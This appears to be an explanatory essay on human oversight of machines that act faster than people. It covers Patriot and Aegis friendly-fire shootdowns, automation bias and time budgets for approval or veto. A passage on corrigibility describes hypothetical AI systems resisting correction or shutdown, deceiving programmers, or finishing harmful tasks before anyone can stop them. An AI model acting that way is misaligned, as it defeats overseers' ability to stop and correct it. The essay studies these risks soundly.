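# Human oversight of machines that act faster than people, in trading, cyber defence and air defence

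## When people become the slow part of a fast system

Human oversight of a machine is the power of people to approve, interrupt or correct what the machine does. Organisations have usually secured it by putting a person between the machine's output and its effect, such as an officer who authorises a missile launch, a trader who confirms an order, or an operator at the control desk of a power plant. This works as long as the person can keep up. In air defence, stock trading, cyber defence and the protection of power grids, machines came to act within seconds or small fractions of a second. People went from approving each action to supervising a stream of them, or stopped taking part in the decision altogether. Operators now face the same difficulty with general-purpose AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out many kinds of task by themselves.

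### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe the person's role in terms of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. On a warship that defends itself with interceptor missiles, for example, radar detects an incoming missile and a computer calculates when and where an interceptor could hit it. With a human in the loop, an officer must approve each launch. With a human on the loop, the computer launches the interceptor unless a supervising officer stops it. With the human out of the loop, no one can intervene before the launch takes effect.

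Human Rights Watch drew the same division for robotic weapons in general in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for banning fully autonomous ones. Its proposed ban also covered weapons whose supervision is so limited that the person is out of the loop in practice. On that reading, a weapon's classification depends on what the supervising officer can do in the time available, not on the officer's presence alone.

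Whether a person must approve each action depends on policy as much as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army study of air defence, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) note that crews of the Patriot missile system can switch between semi-automatic and automatic modes during operation.

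Hawley and colleagues also reproduce a finer scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, with ten levels between full manual control and a computer that ignores its operator. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a restricted time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level seven, the computer acts first and then informs the operator. Much of the difference between these levels depends on how long the operator has to veto.

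### The time budget

A person can approve an action only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) ≤ *T*

where *T* is the time budget: the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which an action still helps. The first two terms depend on what psychologists call situation awareness. In the definition by Mica Endsley that Hawley and colleagues use, this means perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting how they will stand in the near future.

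Suppose the ship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in 25,000 / 300, or about 83 seconds. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the interceptor needs time to fly. If it flies at 600 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship, the crew has to launch within about 58 seconds of detection. If the crew also wants time for a second shot, and needs five seconds to see that the first one missed, it must launch the first within about 38 seconds.

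Suppose, in round numbers, that the officer takes 10 seconds to notice the track, 20 to identify it, 10 to decide and 5 to give the order, a total of 45 seconds. That is fast enough if the plan is to fire once, but too slow if the plan includes a second shot. Against a missile three times as fast, the officer would have only 14 seconds to approve even a single shot, so prior approval by this officer would be impossible. Practice and better displays can shorten the time the officer needs, and a longer-range radar can lengthen the time available, but a faster missile cancels the gain.

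Moving the officer from in the loop to on the loop doesn't change the inequality, because a considered veto takes the same noticing, understanding and deciding as a considered approval. It does change what happens when the officer is late. If an officer in the loop is late, the system doesn't launch and the ship may be hit, whereas if an officer on the loop is late, the system launches, perhaps at a friendly aircraft.

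Some deployed systems leave very little time for either. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel's Iron Dome sends its operator a recommended response a split second after detecting a rocket, and the operator must then decide at once for the interception to work. The United States first deployed C-RAM, a rapid-firing gun for use against rockets and mortar shells, in Iraq in 2005. Human Rights Watch cites the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who put the time for overriding it at half a second. A US Army publication nonetheless described the C-RAM operator as certifying the target. An operator can press a button in half a second, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether the machine has identified the target correctly in that time.

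### The number of decisions

People can also become the slow part of a system in which no single event is fast, if cases arrive more quickly than the staff can judge them. Suppose a security team receives 200 alerts an hour, and an analyst needs three minutes to judge each one. Each hour then brings 600 minutes of work, enough to occupy ten people, even if the attacks behind the alerts unfold over weeks. The minimum number of people needed is the arrival rate multiplied by the time per case. In practice the team needs more than ten, because alerts come in bursts and analysts take breaks. A team of five can leave half the alerts unread or give each one 90 seconds, and in either case someone may still report that a human reviews the alerts.

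Adding staff relieves this bottleneck but costs money. It does little for the officer with 14 seconds, because ten officers do not understand a radar track ten times as fast as one. Both bottlenecks can also occur in a single attack. If eight missiles arrived at once and each needed 45 seconds of attention, one officer would need six minutes to deal with them all.

Military policy recognises both speed and volume as problems. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (those too fast or too numerous for ordinary handling). The exemption covers only weapons that select materiel targets, such as incoming missiles,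 not people. Hawley and colleagues gave the same two reasons for automating Patriot: threats approached faster than before, and operators had to handle more of them.

### Why supervising is harder than operating

When people cannot approve every action, they usually watch instead and step in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this leaves them with the harder job. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers of these plants automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the automated system and take over in abnormal conditions.

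The first problem with monitoring is that people struggle to stay attentive. Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm has failed.

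Taking over is no easier. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, just when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must act at once has no time for this and decides on minimal information. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control, so the first visible sign comes late. In terms of the inequality, automation lengthens the time a person needs to understand and can shorten the time budget.

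Bainbridge's deepest objection is that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for a human supervisor. A computer that follows fully specified rules applies them faster than a person can and takes more variables into account, so nobody can verify in real time that it is applying them correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the supervisor has no sound basis for that judgement either.

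People in that position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that the more reliable the automation is, the more performance suffers when it fails. When a machine has a good record, its supervisor has good reason to trust it but gets less practice at questioning its output.

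Deferring to the machine is sometimes correct, however. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 jets, which the US Navy launches from aircraft carriers by catapult. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The flight manual requires them to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. Kahn argues more broadly that putting a person in front of a machine can give a false sense of security and may even add to the risk. But a catapult launch is a narrow, often repeated task, and trust in a machine is easiest to justify for tasks of that kind.

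Bainbridge's argument also has limits. The half-hour figure applies to displays where little happens, and she accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that the ironies she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

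She advised matching the remedy to the speed of the failure. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Manual shutdown is usable where operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

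### Approving, stopping and correcting

Few would say that automatic shutdown ends human control of a reactor, even though it takes the decision in the moment away from people. Oversight covers three powers. Prior approval is a person's consent to a single action before it happens. The ability to stop is the standing power of a person or institution to halt a system while it runs. The ability to correct afterwards is the power to change the system, and repair the harm where possible, before it acts again.

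On the warship, prior approval means authorising each interceptor before it launches. The ability to stop means switching off automatic firing, which remains useful as long as further launches could do harm. To correct the system afterwards, the navy might rewrite the rules the computer uses to tell a missile from an airliner. It has weeks to do this, but the correction cannot undo a hit on the wrong aircraft. People can therefore have one of these powers without the others. For example, drivers do not approve or stop the firing of an airbag, but a manufacturer can recall and replace a faulty model.

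Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned early that people might be too slow to stop a machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can escape its makers' control without being more intelligent than they are. If it finishes its task before they understand what it is doing, their criticism comes too late to matter. He therefore rejected the belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it.

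In Wiener's analysis, a machine is too fast if its operators learn of its mistakes too late to act on them. They may have a working off switch and not know in time that they should use it, just as a patient with ataxia has working muscles but falls over without a reliable sense of where the limbs are. This can happen even when the process is slow. In one of his examples, a bottle factory follows a program for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

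He therefore concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine effectively once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a learning machine that controlled the launch of weapons after training on war games. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might pursue a winning score even if the country did not survive. Under his approach, people exercise control before the machine runs, and they have the difficult task of stating its purpose correctly.

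Half a century later, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, started from the expectation that those people will get it wrong. As goals grow more complex, programmers become less likely to specify them perfectly on the first try, and so they need to keep the power to correct. Correctable AI, which this literature calls corrigible AI, lets its operators stop, change or retrain it and does not work against them when they do. Soares and colleagues set four minimum conditions:

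- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They saw little difficulty with the AI of 2015, since a programmer who found a bug could simply stop the program and change it. The conditions were for more capable systems, which might have both an incentive to resist correction and the means to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concentrates on how an agent responds to a request to shut down, leaving aside deception and the upkeep of safety measures. It ties the requirement to specified circumstances, because the right shutdown behaviour may differ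 between them. Bainbridge had described a physical example of this problem, in which an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised and can't simply be switched off.

None of the four conditions mentions time. An AI agent could meet all of them, and so accept being stopped, yet still finish a harmful task before anyone thought to send the command. Older machines, such as interceptor batteries and trading programs, can show what happens when only time runs short, because they don't try to resist their operators. The question for each case is which of the three powers people lose when machines speed up. Prior approval has the earliest deadline and seems the most likely to be lost, but it is less clear what happens to the other two.

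## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed the three people aboard them. A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station where soldiers watch the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, with the human in the loop, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, with the human on the loop, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

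### A mode designed for nuclear war

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once people had authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. That suited a weapon meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Nearly every object on the radar there would be hostile, as Breaking Defense points out, and letting one through could kill millions of people. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace that it shares with friendly aircraft.

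Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. The studies indicated that it should not be preferred against conventional aircraft, because its logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore told units in its first tactical guidance not to use automatic mode. It kept the mode because Safeguard had made it available and it might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

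The 1991 Gulf War overturned that guidance. Upgrades begun in 1988 had given Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, such as the Scuds Iraq was now firing. Engaging a Scud was too complex and too quick for an operator to take part in directly, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. The number of Scuds Patriot hit is disputed, but the Army came home very confident in the system and kept using automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley drafted a warning about this, the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*. It had little effect, and the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

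### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

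The crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the 45 seconds the ship's officer needed in the earlier example, but they had little information to base a judgement on. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

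According to the British board, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They believed a missile was heading for their own radar, so waiting would have looked more dangerous than firing.

Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that it was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator approved the shot. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. The British summary doesn't specify the mode, though it describes the crew as deciding and launching. In either mode, to save the Tornado the crew would have had to doubt the symbol on the screen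 within a minute, without a second source of information.

### The F-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley interprets this as commanders wanting a "second look" before each engagement. In effect, the order restored human approval before firing without changing the software.

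The arrangement failed on 2 April near Karbala, in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the order in effect allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

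The newest type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. Hawley believes that the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a nearby F-18. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. CNAS considers this explanation possible but regards the reason for the hit as still unknown.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from Central Command, the US headquarters responsible for the war. In this account, operators at two batteries and at the command centre all mistook the F-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. Each matching report made them more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, with no misunderstanding of the order. *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes a fault that might connect the two accounts.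 When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. If that happened here, the agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a missile, because they shared the source of the error.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, adds detail from unnamed Army sources. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion before and during the invasion and had seen false missile tracks on its screens in Kuwait. A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war, but according to an internal Army report nobody told the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. On the night of the shootdown, the screen showed a missile heading for the battery. The operators could have called up the track's speed, which would have helped them tell an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone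 checked. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so no one is likely to settle the differences between these accounts.

Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, caught the error when its display showed a second F-18, flying with White's, as an enemy missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was further from the apparent threat and had more time. Its officers examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen missile tracks at once and lost contact with headquarters. It had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but if they had been missiles, the officers' distrust could have got their own soldiers killed.

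### Two engagements out of eleven

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators, gives the usual measure of the failure. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly fire. This figure counts only targets that US units fired on, so it excludes allied Patriot units and the many friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked without firing.

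Ding gives a higher rate, three out of 12 or 25%, by including an incident between the two shootdowns. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, hurting no one. This was also friendly fire, but the F-16 fired on the Patriot radar, so it should not count as a mistaken engagement by Patriot.

Patriot mistakenly shot down a tiny fraction of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put coalition flights at 41,000, so the two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,500, or 0.005%. They still made up 18% of Patriot's engagements because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all while making the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2 in 902, or about 0.2%. The logic inherited from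 Safeguard suits a battle of that kind, in which most of what approaches is hostile, but in Iraq almost everything in the air was friendly.

The Board similarly found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, as a heavy missile attack would require, and poorly suited to this war. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the nine did any damage. Any remedy that slowed Patriot down would put some of that protection at risk.

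### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the failure to decisions that other people had made years before the shootdowns.

The first cause was the design. Automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where an operator could influence the engagement while it ran. As in Bainbridge's process plants, operators got the tasks the designers could not automate, and the designers paid little attention to whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the developers did not fully correct this, and the Army did not teach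 operators to expect it.

Training made matters worse because it was short for such a complex system and consisted largely of drills, so crews became good at routines without learning to question an odd track. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. According to *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado, whereas the captain of a Navy ship with the Aegis air defence system might have 18 years' experience. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

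Patriot's apparent success in 1991 also discouraged doubt. The result was automation bias, from which Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. The Army could say that Patriot was under "positive human control", as policy required, but in Hawley's experience this might mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

The Tornado case supports the claim, particularly if CNAS is right about the mode, because the approval step would then have been in place and made no difference. The F-18 case supports it less directly, because the tactical director gave permission without realising it rather than deferring to the machine. Deeper knowledge of the system would probably have prevented that. Hawley is less sure that training can solve the general problem. He says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise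 a complex automated system reliably, and he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for such a job. If he is right, better crews would make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody could count on them to catch every one.

### Where the investigators put the fault

The American and British authorities explained the Tornado's loss differently. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US Defense Department news story, Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but found the rules not robust enough to protect a misclassified aircraft. It also listed the broad missile criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications, the unloaded codes and the planning of flight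 routes as contributing factors. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause.

The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and blamed the operating protocol, the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF, and the weak links between air defence systems, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Training exercises had already exposed the IFF problem many times, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had produced a lasting fix. It recommended giving operators more control.

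Ding blames the way the Pentagon and its contractors developed the software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements at the start, contractors build to them, and soldiers try the system near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding finds a precedent in the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A timing error had built up in the software because the computer had run too long without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer that long.

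Ding contrasts this with two older theories. The first is that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Ding grants that this fits the false track in the F-18 case, but most of the IFF problems were well known and so could have been foreseen. The second is that experienced operators and careful organisations keep such systems safe. Ding doubts that experts would have done much better, because they too would have had little time and little information to justify overruling the classification.

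The British finding about the missile criteria supports Ding's argument, since users might have been able to narrow the criteria to the missiles Iraq actually had if developers had listened to them. But software development doesn't explain why the communications equipment was still in transit, or why aircraft routes didn't take account of the positions of Patriot batteries. The southern battery that held its fire used the same kind of system, but its officers had more time and used it to check the data. Ding explains well why Patriot misidentified aircraft, but Hawley and the British board explain better why nobody corrected the error before firing.

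In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, McCarthy (2013) examines which controls were missing in the Tornado case, instead of which part failed. McCarthy's requirements include a second way to identify aircraft when the first fails, and enough control for an operator to end an engagement under way. Patriot had an abort function, but it helps only if someone discovers the mistake while the missile is in the air. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F-18 case for not using it. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command later decided against any disciplinary action.

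### The price of asking first

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only with specific authorisation from the Air Force controller. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to be practical, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". US units launched no more Patriots in that campaign. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept, so the restriction was never tested against one.

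Under the new rule, the time available had to cover a request and a reply as well as the decision. If a battery has one minute and the two messages take 30 seconds, the controller has 30 seconds to notice, understand and decide, less than the Tornado crew had. But the controller may have a wider view of the airspace and can recognise an aircraft that the battery cannot. The delay makes sense when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles, as in the last weeks of the invasion, but it could be disastrous in a heavy missile attack.

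The Army later found a way to restore prior approval that takes less time than a call to the Air Force. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the makeshift use of standby and requires the operator's explicit consent to each engagement. However, the crew see the same symbol that misled the computer, so the value of their consent depends on their skill. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not lengthened their training substantially, and tests of new software still produced incidents like those of 2003.

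Throughout, people could still stop Patriot between engagements, and they had the hours or days this took. CNAS credits the crews and commanders with halting the system soon after each mistake, and argues that a fully autonomous version might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. The conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred, since Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Stopping the system could not save the aircraft already under fire, and when the Air Force kept it stopped, it also gave up much of the defence against missiles. Hawley reported that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot in 2017.

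## Naval and Gulf air defence from the Vincennes to 2026

The US Navy already leaned towards having a person approve each shot before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 made that the obvious remedy. It did so with Aegis, the combined radar, computer and missile system that defends its cruisers and destroyers. Navy crews have still shot down an airliner and one of their own jets, both times because an officer decided to fire.

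### How Aegis divides the work

An Aegis crew chooses in advance how much the system does by itself, using settings called doctrines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these settings. With no doctrines switched on, sailors label each radar track friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Identification doctrines let the computer do the labelling. Under Auto SM, named after the ship's Standard Missile, the computer also picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew, who must fire the missile themselves, so the human stays in the loop. Under Auto-Special, the computer fires at any threat that meets the set conditions unless someone halts it, an arrangement known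 as having a human on the loop.

Patriot has a close equivalent of each setting, so comparing the two systems shows how different organisations use similar machines. Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default. The Navy assigns several qualified officers and enlisted sailors to identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the computer is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty. If a contact did not reply, they were to get as many aircraft as possible to investigate it, but if time was short they had to assume it was an enemy, which favoured firing.

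Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human, and conclude that neither rules out disaster. Their comparison can't show which practice is safer, because it rests on a few accidents with no count of the engagements that went well. The contrast is also weaker than it sounds, because they report, as CNAS did, that Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, which means a person confirmed the wrong target in those cases too.

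The Navy's worst case involved the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to carry Aegis. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. If the crew had accepted the computer's output, they would have held their fire. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against automation, though the sailors seem to have misread the information under stress rather than considered and rejected it.

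### The Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Its two crew members ejected and survived. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement, had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, so the cruiser's crew had good reason to expect missiles. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

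The cruiser Gettysburg had operated with the carrier it was protecting on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to the defence news site TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Gettysburg entered the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched three days later. The team in its combat information centre, where sailors follow the radar picture and control the weapons, did not understand when the jets would leave or how they were supposed to return.

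The equipment for telling friend from foe was also failing. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times reports that after the strikes began, it went down for about three hours and came back about two hours before the shootdown. The IFF system sometimes showed out-of-date replies or failed to display replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted form. Crew members had not properly reported these problems up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch that night did not know that IFF wasn't working.

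Their ignorance of the faults mattered because the faults made a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose, for illustration, that a working IFF system displays a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft. A missile never replies, so a missing reply is 1 / 0.02, or 50, times as likely with a missile as with a friendly aircraft. If faults reduce the 98 to 60, a missing reply is only 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, times as likely with a missile. A crew that believes the system is working will mistake this weak evidence for very strong evidence.

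The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Navy expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to voice concern. As the jets came back, the watch in the combat information centre was changing, and a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which required reducing the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had a fault, and some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

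Two Super Hornets approaching the carrier therefore appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The team took them for cruise missiles, and Hodges decided to fire. The first missile destroyed one of the jets, which was serving as a tanker. The crew of the second jet, which had just refuelled from it, saw the explosion and then a missile turning towards them. They accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

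Both launches took place between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed a blue symbol, the mark of a friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to cease or hold fire for "almost five minutes". TWZ reports that there were calls to cease fire, but people ignored or did not hear them.

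An order in the first few seconds might have prevented the second launch. After that minute, an order could have protected only later targets, such as the third jet. By then at least one display in the strike group marked the track as friendly, but Hodges, who was deciding whether to fire, did not get that information in time, and the people who had it were slow to act on it.

### The investigators' verdict

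The investigators held Hodges responsible and judged the decision to fire wrong and imprudent, given all the information available to a captain in that position. They also found that earlier decisions, some outside the captain's control, had narrowed the options, and that the team had been unable to help Hodges regain an accurate picture. People at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame for failing to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

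The Navy's public explanation emphasises human failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members stepping in when a colleague makes a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, although its account includes the IFF malfunction. However, TWZ quotes the investigators citing the deficient condition of both IFF and Link 16 in their reasoning. Navy officials also told reporters that the IFF problem was a software fault affecting many ships besides Gettysburg.

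Faulty equipment therefore contributed, even if a better-prepared crew would have caught the error. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. More than 30 of its warships had been involved in the fighting in the region, so the repairs may keep many crews from meeting the same fault.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

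On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US headquarters for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It gave no cause and announced an investigation.

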